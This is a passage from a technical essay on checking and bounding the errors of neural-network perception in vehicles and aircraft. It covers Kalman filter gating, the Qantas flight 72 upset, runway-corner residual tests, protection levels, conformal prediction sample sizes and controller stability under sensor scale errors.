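A better motion model helps much more than a more sophisticated test statistic. Suppose the object ahead is a parked truck and the car measures its own movement accurately, so that Q, the variance that unpredictable motion adds each second, is 0.01 square metres instead of 3.2. The gain falls to 0.095, and the same drift now adds 0.1/0.095 = 1.05 metres to each innovation once the filter has settled. That is one standard deviation, which the CUSUM test would typically catch within 20 to 30 seconds, when the camera is 2 or 3 metres off. But a truck creeping forward at 0.1 metres per second would produce the same innovations, so the alarm is evidence of a camera fault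 only if the truck really is parked.

A second sensor avoids this ambiguity about motion. If a radar measures the same distance with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the difference between the radar and camera measurements has a standard deviation of 1.12 metres, however the truck moves. The drift reaches the 99 percent threshold of 2.9 metres after 29 seconds.

### When the gate rejects good data

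The threshold depends on S, so an overconfident filter sets its gate too narrow. In the earlier case where the camera's true variance was 5.76 but the filter used R = 1, the innovations had a standard deviation of 3.6 metres instead of 2.24. A gate at 5.8 metres would reject about 11 percent of the good readings instead of 1 percent.

That filter would recover, because its positive Q makes S grow after every rejection, which widens the gate. The filter with Q set to zero, which treated a shrinking gap as fixed, would not recover. With a 99 percent gate, and ignoring the camera's noise, it starts rejecting good measurements at the eleventh second. The estimate then stays at 42 metres and S never grows, so each later reading fails by a wider margin as the gap shrinks. After a minute, the error is 27 metres, compared with 15 without a gate.

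Gramling describes the same failure in spacecraft, where a filter begins to reject measurements because its covariance has become "overly optimistic". If the estimate is still good, operators can keep it and reset the covariance. A car has to detect this problem without operators, but a broken sensor and an overconfident covariance both cause a long run of rejections, and the filter alone can't distinguish between them.

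Networks that adjust a filter's gain can also affect its gate. Kim and colleagues, whose Schur-Neural KF keeps the covariance within mathematically possible limits, simulated a robot locating itself from three beacons. In about a tenth of the time steps, a fault shifted all three bearings by 9 to 11 standard deviations. Each filter rejected readings above the 99 percent threshold.

| Filter | Faulty readings rejected | Good readings rejected |
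|---|---|---|
| Schur-Neural KF | 93.7% | 2.5% |
| Conventional extended Kalman filter, tuned | 83.9% | 3.8% |
| The same kind of filter with a learned correction to its gain | 81.4% | 8.3% |

All three filters exceeded the intended false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The filter with the learned gain correction had the most false alarms, even though its covariance on fault-free runs was too large in the directions that Kim and colleagues examined (its NIS averaged 1.42, where 2 is correct). Its wide gate probably accepted more faulty readings, which corrupted the estimate and made the next good readings look wrong.

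### Qantas flight 72

Engineers can also screen measurements with hand-written rules, but those rules cover only the fault patterns that someone anticipated. On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers twice pitched the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many when the first manoeuvre threw them against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the commands to the way the computers screened angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

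The aircraft had three units that supplied this angle. The computers compared their readings 25 times a second, and if one differed from the median by more than a threshold for over a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. For control they used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those differed too much from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then used the current average for one sample, without comparing the three units or limiting how fast the value could change.

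| Fault in unit 1 | Response |
|---|---|
| Sudden lasting jump | Hold the old value, then use units 2 and 3 |
| Steady runaway | The same, once the error passes the threshold |
| One short spike | Hold the old value, then return to normal |
| More spikes during the hold | Ignore them |
| A second spike 1.2 seconds after the start of the first | Use it |

On flight 72, unit 1 began sending spikes of 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.3. In the manufacturer's reconstruction, the first spike started a hold and another was present when the hold ended, so the computers used the average, about 26 degrees. They treated this as an approaching stall and moved the elevators by 10 degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's sidestick had no effect.

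Airbus introduced the rule after a test flight in 1991, when units 2 and 3, whose sensors sat close together on the right side of the aircraft, were briefly wrong at the same time and outvoted the correct unit 1. The redesigned algorithm included the 1.2-second hold. Airbus's safety assessment put the probability of two units failing together below one in a billion per flight hour. It also considered runaways and spikes from a single unit, and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. The designers knew that spikes occurred, but in their experience a flight had very few, and the supplier's failure analysis didn't include a unit that kept producing them.

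This was a good rule by most standards. The ATSB found no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which the rule had caused an unwanted pitch-down. But any rule that holds an old value must eventually accept a new one, and this rule did so without a check. The engineers also had years of experience with how angle-of-attack sensors fail. Nobody has a comparable record of failures for a network, whose output may flicker at a rate that depends on the passing scenery.

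### Checking a network against a runway

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a test used in satellite navigation, doesn't depend on the timing of a fault. A GPS receiver solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. Four satellite ranges always fit some solution exactly, however wrong they are. With a fifth range, the receiver can detect an error, and with a sixth, it can identify a single bad satellite. To do this, it computes the best-fitting position and tests the residuals.

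Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted one version of RAIM to a camera on an aircraft approaching a runway. The steps are:

1. A network finds the four corners of the runway in the image. For each corner it outputs two coordinates, each with a standard deviation, trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood.
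2. A solver takes the surveyed positions of the real corners and finds the aircraft pose (three numbers for position and three for orientation) that best matches the eight image coordinates, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
3. The software projects the surveyed corners back into the image from that pose. The differences from the network's corners are the residuals.
4. It divides each residual by its standard deviation and adds up the squares. If the errors are as the network states, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom.

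They trained on 10,093 runway images and validated on 1,261. Depending on the network, the average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels in a crop 224 pixels wide, and the software processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. On ordinary validation images, the test statistic closely followed the chi-squared distribution, which means the stated uncertainties were about right for this purpose.

The detection test simulated a network that places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, by keeping the real predictions and moving the surveyed far corners 184 metres farther away. No aircraft pose fits both ends of the runway with this mismatch, and the statistics for these cases were clearly separate from those for ordinary cases.

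This shows that the geometry works, but the test was fairly easy. Every case had the same large fault, and none was a failure the network produced by itself. We therefore cannot estimate from this result how often the monitor would catch natural failures, which may be smaller or affect all four corners. Valentin and colleagues also call for further validation on real-world images. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which extends the dataset they used, notes that studies of vision-only landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

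The test also misses errors that look like a change of pose, and more data wouldn't fix this. If the network shifts all four corners 10 pixels to the right, they look almost exactly as they would if the camera had turned slightly to the left. The solver finds that pose, so the residuals nearly vanish even though the estimated heading is wrong. The eight coordinates can err in eight independent directions, and six of those look like a change of pose. An error equally likely to point in any direction therefore leaves, on average, only a quarter of its squared size in the residuals.

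Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault at all if the errors are perfectly correlated. Some correlation is likely because one network computes all four corners from the same image features. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for GPS satellites, which have separate clocks and transmitters.

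### Which miscalibration blinds the monitor

The monitor divides by the network's predicted standard deviations, so errors in them change the test statistic. If they are all c times the actual values, the statistic is 1/c² times what it should be. With two degrees of freedom and correct standard deviations, the probability that the statistic for a healthy measurement exceeds a threshold T is exp(−T/2), which is 1 percent at T = 9.21. With the miscalibrated ones, the probability becomes exp(−c²T/2), which is 0.01 raised to the power c² at the same threshold.

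The table adds the chance of detecting a fault that contributes five actual standard deviations to the residuals.

| Stated standard deviation | False alarms | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Half the actual value (overconfident) | 32% | over 99.9% |
| Correct | 1% | 98% |
| Twice the actual value (underconfident) | 1 in 100 million | 16% |

An overconfident network causes too many false alarms, and an underconfident one makes the monitor miss bad measurements. Valentin and colleagues explain both effects correctly, but then recommend slight underconfidence because, they say, it keeps the monitor sensitive while producing more false alarms. Those are the effects of overconfidence, so the remark contradicts their own explanation. Their network was slightly overconfident. They estimate that its standard deviations should be about 20 percent larger, which by this formula means a false alarm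 rate of about 4 percent instead of 1 percent.

Their printed algorithm also contains an error. It computes the chi-squared probability density at the test statistic and rejects the image if the density is above a threshold. For two degrees of freedom, the density is highest when the residuals are zero, so this rule rejects the best fits and accepts the worst. The accompanying text gives the correct rule, which is to reject the image when the statistic itself is too large.

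A variance that is somewhat too large makes a filter or a safety margin safer, but it makes a monitor miss more faults. With the variance inflated tenfold, as in Liu and colleagues' filter, a monitor would almost never detect the five-standard-deviation fault. An engineer who inflates R should therefore keep the original, calibrated variance for the monitor.

### Monitors that examine the input

Navigators also reject some measurements without looking at their values. Gramling's examples include signals that pass too low through the atmosphere or too close to the Sun. The equivalent for a network is an out-of-distribution detector, which tries to recognise images unlike those in the training data.

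*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes several such monitors in a landing system that the Swiss company Daedalean developed and studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration. One uses satellite and inertial navigation to check that the aircraft is roughly where the system is meant to operate. Others check the image's brightness, contrast, entropy and sharpness. Another uses an ensemble of four networks that read the runway's geometry from a small crop of the image. It rejects the crop if the ensemble's total variance, which includes the disagreement between the networks, is too large.

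They tested this last monitor on real runway crops and on crops that an earlier network had wrongly identified as runways during flights. At the chosen threshold, its recall was 0.964 and its precision was 0.986. The positive result appears to be an accepted runway, so the monitor accepted 96.4 percent of the real runways, and 98.6 percent of the crops it accepted contained one. A looser threshold raised recall to 0.991 but lowered precision to 0.876. The real runways it rejected were very far away, very close or hard to see.

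Those are good results for a simple score, though somewhat inflated, since the team chose the threshold on the same images. The task was also to recognise crops with no runway in them, whereas in Valentin's 184-metre error the image contains an ordinary runway and the network misreads it. An ensemble can miss such an error if its networks share it. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a designer must justify assuming that the networks don't share errors, and their own four networks differed only in their random starting weights.

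Input monitors and residual tests complement each other. An input monitor can reject an unfamiliar image even when there is nothing to compare the network's output with, but it may also reject images the network would have interpreted correctly. A residual test can detect a wrong output on a familiar image, but only if the error conflicts with other information.

### Diagnosing a whole perception system

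A car's perception software contains many modules, and one bad output can cause several tests to fail. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), Antonante, Carlone and colleagues represent the modules and the tests between them as a diagnostic graph, then search for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results. If the obstacles detected by the camera don't match those detected by the radar or the lidar, but the radar and lidar match each other, the smallest explanation is one fault in the camera. They also provide a probabilistic version that can account for some faults being more likely than others, and a neural network that learns to predict the faults from the graph.

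The explanation with the fewest faults is usually a good guess, but the radar and the lidar could be wrong in the same way. Antonante, Carlone and colleagues use older work on computers that test one another to derive limits on what such a system can diagnose. A basic result in that field is that identifying up to t faulty units requires at least 2t + 1 units, so identifying one fault requires at least three modules and identifying two requires at least five.

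*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses a simpler majority check. Several different perception models report the objects in a zone around the vehicle, and the system excludes inconsistent results before combining the rest. The check depends on the models making independent errors, because a majority vote can't catch an error that most of them share.

### Redundancy and a trusted model

A residual exists only when there is more information than the estimate needs. In the Daedalean system, networks output six numbers about the runway, which software converts into the six numbers of the aircraft's pose. Some pose always fits exactly, so a single image leaves no residual to test. Balduzzi and colleagues had good reasons not to rely on the four corners alone, since trees can hide them and a small corner error can cause a large altitude error. But with this choice, any check on the geometry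 has to come from another sensor or from the next image, through the innovations of the Kalman filter that follows.

The extra information also has to come with a relationship the engineer trusts. A surveyed runway provides one because its corners don't move. Even then, passing the test doesn't establish how large the remaining error could be. That requires a protection level, which *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) addresses for cameras.

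The car following another car has less information for checking its distance measurement, because its network outputs one number for one unknown and nobody has surveyed the vehicle ahead. An engineer could compute a second distance from the point where that vehicle's tyres meet the road. From a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, this point is 2.6 degrees below the horizon at 33 metres and 1.9 degrees below it at 45, a difference that a camera can easily measure. But if the road ahead falls by 1.2 percent, the point also appears 2.6 degrees below the horizon at 45 metres. The check would then flag a correct reading of 45 metres as wrong, or confirm a wrong reading of 33.

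## Bounding rare, large errors

A measurement can pass every run-time check and still be wrong, so engineers also need to know how large an undetected error could be. The variance isn't enough to determine this, because it describes the typical size of the errors and safety depends on the rare, large ones in the tail of the distribution.

Suppose the car's camera has distance errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre in 99 percent of images and 3 metres in the 1 percent that show haze. The overall variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08 square metres, close to the filter's R of 1. If the errors came from a single Gaussian with that variance, about one in ten million would exceed 5.5 metres. In this mixture, about one in 1,500 does.

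The same thing happens in satellite navigation. *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) reports that error distributions usually look Gaussian near the centre but rarely in the tails. Because conditions change over time, the data mix periods with different variances, which makes large errors more common than a Gaussian would predict.

### Protection levels

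GPS was not designed to land aircraft, and its satellites occasionally broadcast wrong information. Aviation authorities therefore added networks of ground stations at precisely surveyed positions. The American network, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), uses 38 stations to monitor the satellites. It broadcasts corrections to aircraft, with a bound on how wrong each might be.

ICAO's *Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2018) sets the requirements for such systems. The table gives the figures for a Category I precision approach, in which instruments guide the aircraft down to about 200 feet above the ground.

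| Term | Meaning | Category I approach |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest error the operation tolerates | 40 m horizontally, 10 to 35 m vertically |
| Protection level | The bound on the current error, which the aircraft computes | Must not exceed the alert limit |
| Integrity risk | The probability of a dangerous error without a timely warning | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Time to alert | The longest permitted delay before the warning | 6 seconds |
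| Availability | The share of time in which the service is usable | 99 to 99.999 percent |

Nobody on board knows the true error, so the decision to continue depends on the protection level. If that level exceeds the alert limit, the crew can't use the guidance, even if the position is perfect. This reduces availability but not safety. The danger arises when the true error exceeds the protection level while the protection level is still within the alert limit. Navigators call this hazardously misleading information.

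The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* gives the calculation. For each satellite, the aircraft's receiver adds four variances, for the satellite's clock and orbit, the ionosphere, the lower atmosphere and the receiver itself. Suppose these are 0.25, 1.44, 0.04 and 0.16 square metres. Their sum is 1.89, a standard deviation of 1.37 metres. The receiver then works out how range errors turn into position errors, which depends on where the satellites are in the sky. If the geometry doubles the error vertically, the vertical standard deviation is 2.75 metres, and

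vertical protection level = 5.33 × 2.75 = 14.7 metres

The aircraft may continue if the vertical alert limit is 35 metres but not if it is 10. The system allows one failure in ten million approaches and assigns 98 percent of that risk to vertical errors. The vertical factor is 5.33 because a Gaussian error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations with that probability. The horizontal factor is larger, at 6.0, because only the remaining 2 percent of the risk is assigned to horizontal errors.

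### Overbounding

This calculation treats the errors as Gaussian, although the system's designers know they aren't. It works because the broadcast standard deviations are deliberately larger than the actual ones. In this practice, called overbounding, engineers choose a Gaussian wide enough that large errors are at least as likely under it as they are in reality.

For the camera in the haze example, the overbounding standard deviation is about 2.5 metres, or 2.4 times the actual one. Errors drawn from a Gaussian that wide exceed 13.3 metres once in ten million times, as often as errors from the real mixture do, and they exceed any smaller distance more often. Beyond 13.3 metres the mixture has the heavier tail, so the overbound no longer holds.

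Walter, Blanch and colleagues (2019), in *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, deal with this by requiring the overbound to hold only up to a threshold. They count any larger range error as a fault and account for faults separately. The total risk is then a sum over the possible states of the system:

P(dangerous error) = Σ P(dangerous error | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ)

Here H₀ is the fault-free state, each other Hᵢ is a particular fault, and P(Hᵢ) is how likely that fault is before any measurement arrives. The overbound limits the first term. To bound the others, engineers need a list of faults, a probability for each, and a monitor that detects most of them.

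### Faults, records and physics

The GPS operator commits to no more than one fault per satellite in 100,000 hours. Walter, Blanch and colleagues want authorities to check such commitments against observations and to raise the figure if the observed rate is higher or the record is too short. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* lists five GPS clock and orbit faults since 2008, including a clock jump equivalent to 20 metres and a wrong orbit that caused errors of over 400 metres. For about 30 satellites, five faults in a decade is roughly two per million satellite-hours, a fifth of the committed rate. Such records take a long time to build up. In *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, Alonso Alonso writes that more than five years of data on Europe's Galileo satellites only "starts to become statistically significant".

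But even a long record can't establish a one-in-ten-million tail by itself. Walter, Enge and DeCleene consider it impossible to know the real distribution that precisely. They say a panel of experts had to accept each error model based on physical knowledge, data from extreme conditions, and simulation.

The ionosphere shows how physical knowledge helps. It usually delays satellite signals by similar amounts at nearby points. On a quiet day, two measurements of the delay at almost the same place differ by about 0.2 metres, but on one disturbed day they differed by more than 3 metres. WAAS tests its measurements against the quiet-day model, and if they don't fit, it raises the broadcast error bounds so far that aircraft lose vertical guidance. It also adds a margin where stations are sparse, in case a disturbance lies between them. Disturbances reduce the availability of vertical guidance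 by less than 0.5 percent.

A camera system would need a similar detector for each condition that makes its errors larger, but the calibration audit by Deng and colleagues leaves open whether software can recognise such conditions.

### Fault probabilities for cameras

*Integrity of Visual Navigation* (Zhu, Joerger and Günther, 2022) reviews attempts to apply this scheme to cameras. Cameras have faults that satellite receivers don't. For example, software that recognises the four corners of a runway can match them to the surveyed corners in 24 ways, only one of which is right. Light also affects each part of an image differently, so a single error distribution doesn't fit every measurement.

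The methods in the review get their fault probabilities from much weaker sources than satellite navigation does. Mario and Rife compared two lane-detection programs and raised an alert when the difference exceeded a preset threshold. Yang and colleagues built a statistical model of wrongly matched features but chose the percentage of wrong matches to suit particular test datasets. Fu and colleagues converted camera measurements into artificial satellite ranges so that existing GPS checks could process them, which leaves much of the camera's error unmonitored. One of Zhu's earlier papers went further and calculated the probability of matching a feature to the wrong landmark, which is only one kind of fault. Zhu and colleagues found no tool that could guarantee the integrity of a position obtained using neural networks, and they left end-to-end networks out of their own framework.

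A more recent design has a complete risk budget. Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, propose an aircraft that navigates by satellite and switches to a camera with inertial sensors if the satellite service fails. They allow the camera branch a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. Of this, 4 × 10⁻⁸ is for extreme noise without a fault, which leaves 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for vision failures such as detecting a feature on the wrong runway. (The article prints 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, but that doesn't add up to the total.) They assume that vision fails on 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches, so the monitor may miss at most

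1.6 × 10⁻⁷ / 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.001

of the failures. That is a demanding target. At 1 percent false alarms, the runway-corner test by Valentin and colleagues would miss 2 percent of faults of five standard deviations, 20 times too many.

The budget is only as reliable as the assumed failure rate. Thys and colleagues started from the 10⁻⁴ suggested in an earlier paper and rounded it up somewhat. They acknowledge that cameras lack the decades of operating experience behind the satellite figures. If vision actually failed on one approach in 100, the budget would allow the monitor to miss only 1.6 of every 100,000 failures.

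### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces an error bound without a list of faults or a Gaussian model. For the camera that measures the distance to the car ahead, it works like this:

1. Collect n images with known distances that the network didn't train on, say 99. This is the calibration set.
2. Compute a score for each image that measures how wrong the network was. Here the score is the size of the distance error.
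3. Choose a miss probability α, sort the scores, and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For α = 0.1 this is the 90th smallest of the 99. Suppose it is 2.8 metres.
4. For each new image, output the network's distance plus or minus 2.8 metres.

The true distance then lies inside the interval with probability at least 1 − α. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the 99 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

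This argument requires the 100 errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent images from the same conditions satisfy this requirement. The errors don't have to be Gaussian or average zero, and the network's own uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong, although a worse network gets a wider interval.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the first stage of a camera landing system, in which a network draws a box around the runway. The next stage looks for the runway's corners inside that box, so the box has to contain all of them. The study trained two versions of the YOLO detector on 11,546 synthetic images, then calibrated and tested the boxes on a set of synthetic and real images.

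The score for each side of the box is how far the runway extends beyond that side. The team allowed each of the four sides a miss probability of α/4, so the probability that any side misses is at most α, even if the misses never coincide. With α = 0.3, at least 70 percent of the enlarged boxes should contain the runway.

| Detector | Margin added to each side | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin |
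|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | fixed number of pixels | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5 | proportional to the box | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | fixed number of pixels | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | proportional to the box | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

All four results exceed the target, probably because boxes often miss on several sides at once. Both detectors scored above 96 out of 100 on the usual measure of overlap, but only about 1 when Zouzou and colleagues counted only boxes that contained the whole runway. Adding the margins raised the latter scores to between 53 and 57.

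The test confirms that the method works at a miss rate of 30 percent, which is about a million times too high for a landing. The coverage figures also describe only boxes that the detector drew, so they exclude runways it failed to detect, for which there is no box to enlarge.

### Ten million examples

Reducing α requires more calibration images. The position (1 − α)(n + 1) can't be greater than n, because the list has only n scores, and this gives

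n ≥ 1/α − 1

Guaranteeing a miss probability of at most α takes at least 1/α − 1 calibration images. With fewer, the only interval that satisfies the guarantee is infinitely wide. The minimum is nine images for α = 0.1 and 9,999,999 for one miss in ten million. With the minimum number of images, the bound is the largest error in the set, so a single mislabelled image can determine it. For the runway boxes, a miss probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ would take about 20 million images, because that probability is divided equally among the four sides of the box. Even if Zouzou and colleagues had used all 2,315 of their test images for calibration, the lowest α with a finite box would have been about 0.17 percent.

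Ten million images are still not really enough, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. The bound is too small if none of the n calibration errors came from the worst ten-millionth of the distribution. The probability of this is

(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ

which is 37 percent for ten million images. It falls to 5 percent at about 30 million.

A system that fails on average once in ten million trials has a probability of (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ of passing n independent trials without a failure. This probability falls to 5 percent at about 30 million trials. An engineer who relies on testing alone therefore needs about 30 million trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in ten million. If there is one failure, the requirement rises to about 47 million trials. At 150 seconds per approach, 30 million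 approaches would take over 140 years of continuous flying.

WAAS has a record of about this size. Pullen, Walter and Enge, in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, examined 4.25 billion position readings from 2004 to 2010. Allowing for correlation, they estimate that these are equivalent to only 28 to 140 million independent readings. At the moment of the largest vertical error in each quarter, the protection level was on average 5.4 times as large as the error. This is strong evidence for WAAS, but it came after the system was certified and aircraft were already using it.

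Dividing the risk into smaller parts, as Thys and colleagues do, reduces the testing needed only if engineers can produce realistic failures on purpose, and for that they have to know how the network fails. Confirming that vision fails on at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches takes about 19,000 approaches without a failure. Confirming that the monitor misses at most one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failures, all detected. At the assumed failure rate, 3,000 natural failures would take about 19 million approaches to occur.

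### Coverage in each condition

The conformal guarantee also holds only on average across conditions. In the haze example, a bound of 2.7 metres covers 99 percent of all errors, but this combines 99.4 percent coverage in clear air with only 64 percent in haze. A car that drives in haze all morning has 64 percent coverage for that whole time.

Aviation doesn't accept this kind of average. Walter, Enge and DeCleene explain that the integrity requirement applies to every approach, so a large safety margin at one airport can't compensate for a small one at another. They allow averaging over a dangerous condition only if it is both rare and unpredictable. Haze may be rare, but drivers can see it and forecasters can often predict it, so it wouldn't meet the second condition.

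Pullen and colleagues think this is too strict for users outside aviation. They estimate that users who accept average risk could divide WAAS's vertical protection levels by 4 and its horizontal ones by 2.5. That may be reasonable for a ship or a bus that uses satellite positions. But they average only over what the user doesn't know, so a condition the car can recognise would still need its own bound.

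Engineers can calibrate separately for each condition. With enough hazy images, the 99 percent bound in haze would be 7.7 metres. The car then has to recognise haze reliably, and each condition needs its own 1/α − 1 images, so finer categories need more data. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful bounds for every individual image.

### Feedback and adaptive methods

A controller can break exchangeability even if the weather never changes. Suppose an engineer collects calibration images while a human drives, usually about 40 metres behind the next car. The network slightly overestimates distance, so under automatic control the car follows at 30 metres. The camera now records cars at closer range than in the calibration set, and the network's errors may differ at that range. Recalibrating on the new images changes the bound, and if the controller uses the bound to choose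 its following distance, the images change again.

One remedy is to treat a whole drive as a single example and use its largest error as the score. Drives with the same controller on similar roads are much closer to exchangeable than successive images. However, n then counts drives rather than images, and the engineer has to start again after changing the controller.

Another remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of calibration images that are more common in use than in the calibration set. The guarantee still holds if the weights are right, but to set them the engineer has to know how the conditions have shifted. Reweighting of roughly this kind didn't help in the calibration audit.

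Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, doesn't require any knowledge of the shift. It adjusts α after every reading:

next α = current α + γ (target α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the true distance was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, and γ sets how fast α adjusts. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. If α falls below zero, the next interval is infinitely wide and must contain the true distance.

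This rule limits the share of misses for any sequence of errors, including one that the controller influences. If α starts at its target, then after T readings the share of misses differs from 10 percent by at most 91/T, which is 0.9 percentage points after 10,000 readings.

That guarantee applies to the long run, not to the next reading. If the car enters a fog bank with α at 0.1, it can get 12 misses in a row before the interval becomes infinite. At one reading per second, that is twice the time to alert for a precision approach. The method also needs the true distance soon after each reading, which a car has only if a better sensor measures it. It still needs large samples, too. With the same γ and a target of one miss in ten million, the guarantee limits the miss rate to two in ten million only after about a billion readings, or 32 years at one per second.

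## Designing a controller around an imperfect estimate

A bound on an estimate's error helps only if the controller uses it. Yet in classical control theory, the best controller treats the estimate as exact. That result depends on assumptions about the error, most of which a learned sensor violates.

### The separation principle

Let x be the car's deviation from the desired gap, so that x = −5 means the car is 5 metres too close. Once a second, the controller issues a command u that changes the gap:

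next x = x + u + w

where w is the unpredictable motion of the vehicle ahead. Suppose the engineer wants to keep a weighted sum of x² and u² small on average, because large deviations are dangerous and hard braking is unpleasant. If the controller had the exact value of x, the best command would be u = −k x, with a gain k that depends on the two weights. Let k be 0.8 here. (The Kalman gain in the running example is also 0.8, but the two numbers are unrelated.)

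In practice the controller has only an estimate x̂, whose error has variance P. The average squared deviation is then

average of x² = x̂² + P

The command can reduce the first term but can't change P, because a Kalman filter's covariance doesn't depend on the commands. The best command is therefore u = −0.8 x̂, exactly as if x̂ were the true value. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence.

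The filter doesn't depend on the controller's gain because it adds the command u to its own prediction, so u shifts the true state and the estimate equally and cancels out of the error. Dean and Recht (2020) write this out for several quantities in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*. The estimation error follows its own equation, which contains neither the state nor the command, so the loop is stable if the filter and the controller are each stable separately.

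Together these results make up the separation principle, which holds for linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. The resulting controller is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. One team can design the filter without knowing the cost, and another can design the controller without knowing R, so only the filter has to change if the car later gets a better camera.

The principle also means that the controller ignores the variance. If the estimate is 33 metres, the command is the same whether the standard deviation is half a metre or five metres. This is optimal for a quadratic cost, which penalises being too close and too far equally, but most drivers would consider being too close worse. Suppose instead that each metre too close is penalised 99 times as heavily as each metre too far. The car should then accept only a 1 percent chance of being too close, which means aiming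 2.33 standard deviations beyond the desired gap. Using the standard deviation of 0.89 metres that the filter computes, the car would add 2.1 metres to the gap, but it should add 4.6 metres given the actual standard deviation of 1.99 metres from the example with the wrong R.

### Doyle's counterexample

Even with a quadratic cost, the best controller for the assumed model may fail if the model is slightly wrong. Engineers measure this sensitivity with the gain margin, the range of factors by which feedback strength can change before the loop becomes unstable.

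When the controller receives every state exactly and acts continuously, the quadratic design stays stable if its loop gain is multiplied by any factor from one half to infinity (Bernhardsson and Åström, *Control System Design*). Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled an open question by showing that no such margin is guaranteed once a Kalman filter supplies the states.

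The proof is an example with two states, one command and one measurement:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Let q be the weight on deviations in the cost and σ the strength of the disturbance w. Suppose the command really has m times the effect that the model assumes. The loop is unstable whenever

m > 1 + 1/(d f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

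With q = σ = 1, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 5.6 percent stronger than in the model. With q = σ = 10,000, 0.01 percent is enough. No choice of q and σ raises this limit above 6.25 percent.

The margin disappears because the filter predicts the effect of each command using m = 1. If m has any other value, part of the command remains in the estimation error. That error affects the next command, so the filter and controller designs are no longer separate.

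Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of every design, and many have done so successfully. Bernhardsson and Åström list spacecraft and aircraft among the applications and note that good models are often available for them. A learned sensor is harder to model than an actuator. Stability in this example depends only on the total gain around the loop, so a sensor that overstates x₁ by 5.6 percent would have the same effect as an actuator whose gain is 5.6 percent too high.

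### Errors that act as a gain

Suppose a network outputs s times the true deviation, and for simplicity let the car use this output directly, without a filter. With a control gain of 0.8, the deviation changes each second according to

next x = x − 0.8 s x = (1 − 0.8 s) x

The deviation shrinks if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the loop is unstable once s exceeds 2.5.

| s | Deviation after 1 second, starting from 1 metre | Size after 10 seconds |
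|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | under 1 mm |
| 2 | −0.6 m | 6 mm |
| 2.5 | −1 m | 1 m |
| 3 | −1.4 m | 29 m |

A covariance cannot express this. Suppose an engineer measures the errors of the network with s = 3 while a human drives, and the deviation x has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The error is 2x, so its standard deviation is 1 metre and the engineer enters R = 1. Another network has s = 1 and random errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so it also gets R = 1. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the second network keeps the car within about 0.8 metres of the desired gap (one standard deviation). The first network produces growing swings until the brakes reach their limit or the cars collide.

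Adding the Kalman filter from the running example raises the limit on s from 2.5 to 3.25, because the filter relies partly on its own prediction. A delay lowers the limit. Without the filter, if the command uses an image that is one second old, the loop is unstable once s exceeds 1.25.

An error of that size is quite plausible because many of the 3D models in the calibration audit were trained with a loss that ignores the overall scale of the scene. If a network overstates every distance by 25 percent, a controller set to keep a gap of 40 metres will target a true gap of 32 metres and respond to deviations from it as if they were 25 percent larger (s = 1.25). The scale error therefore biases the gap and changes the loop gain.

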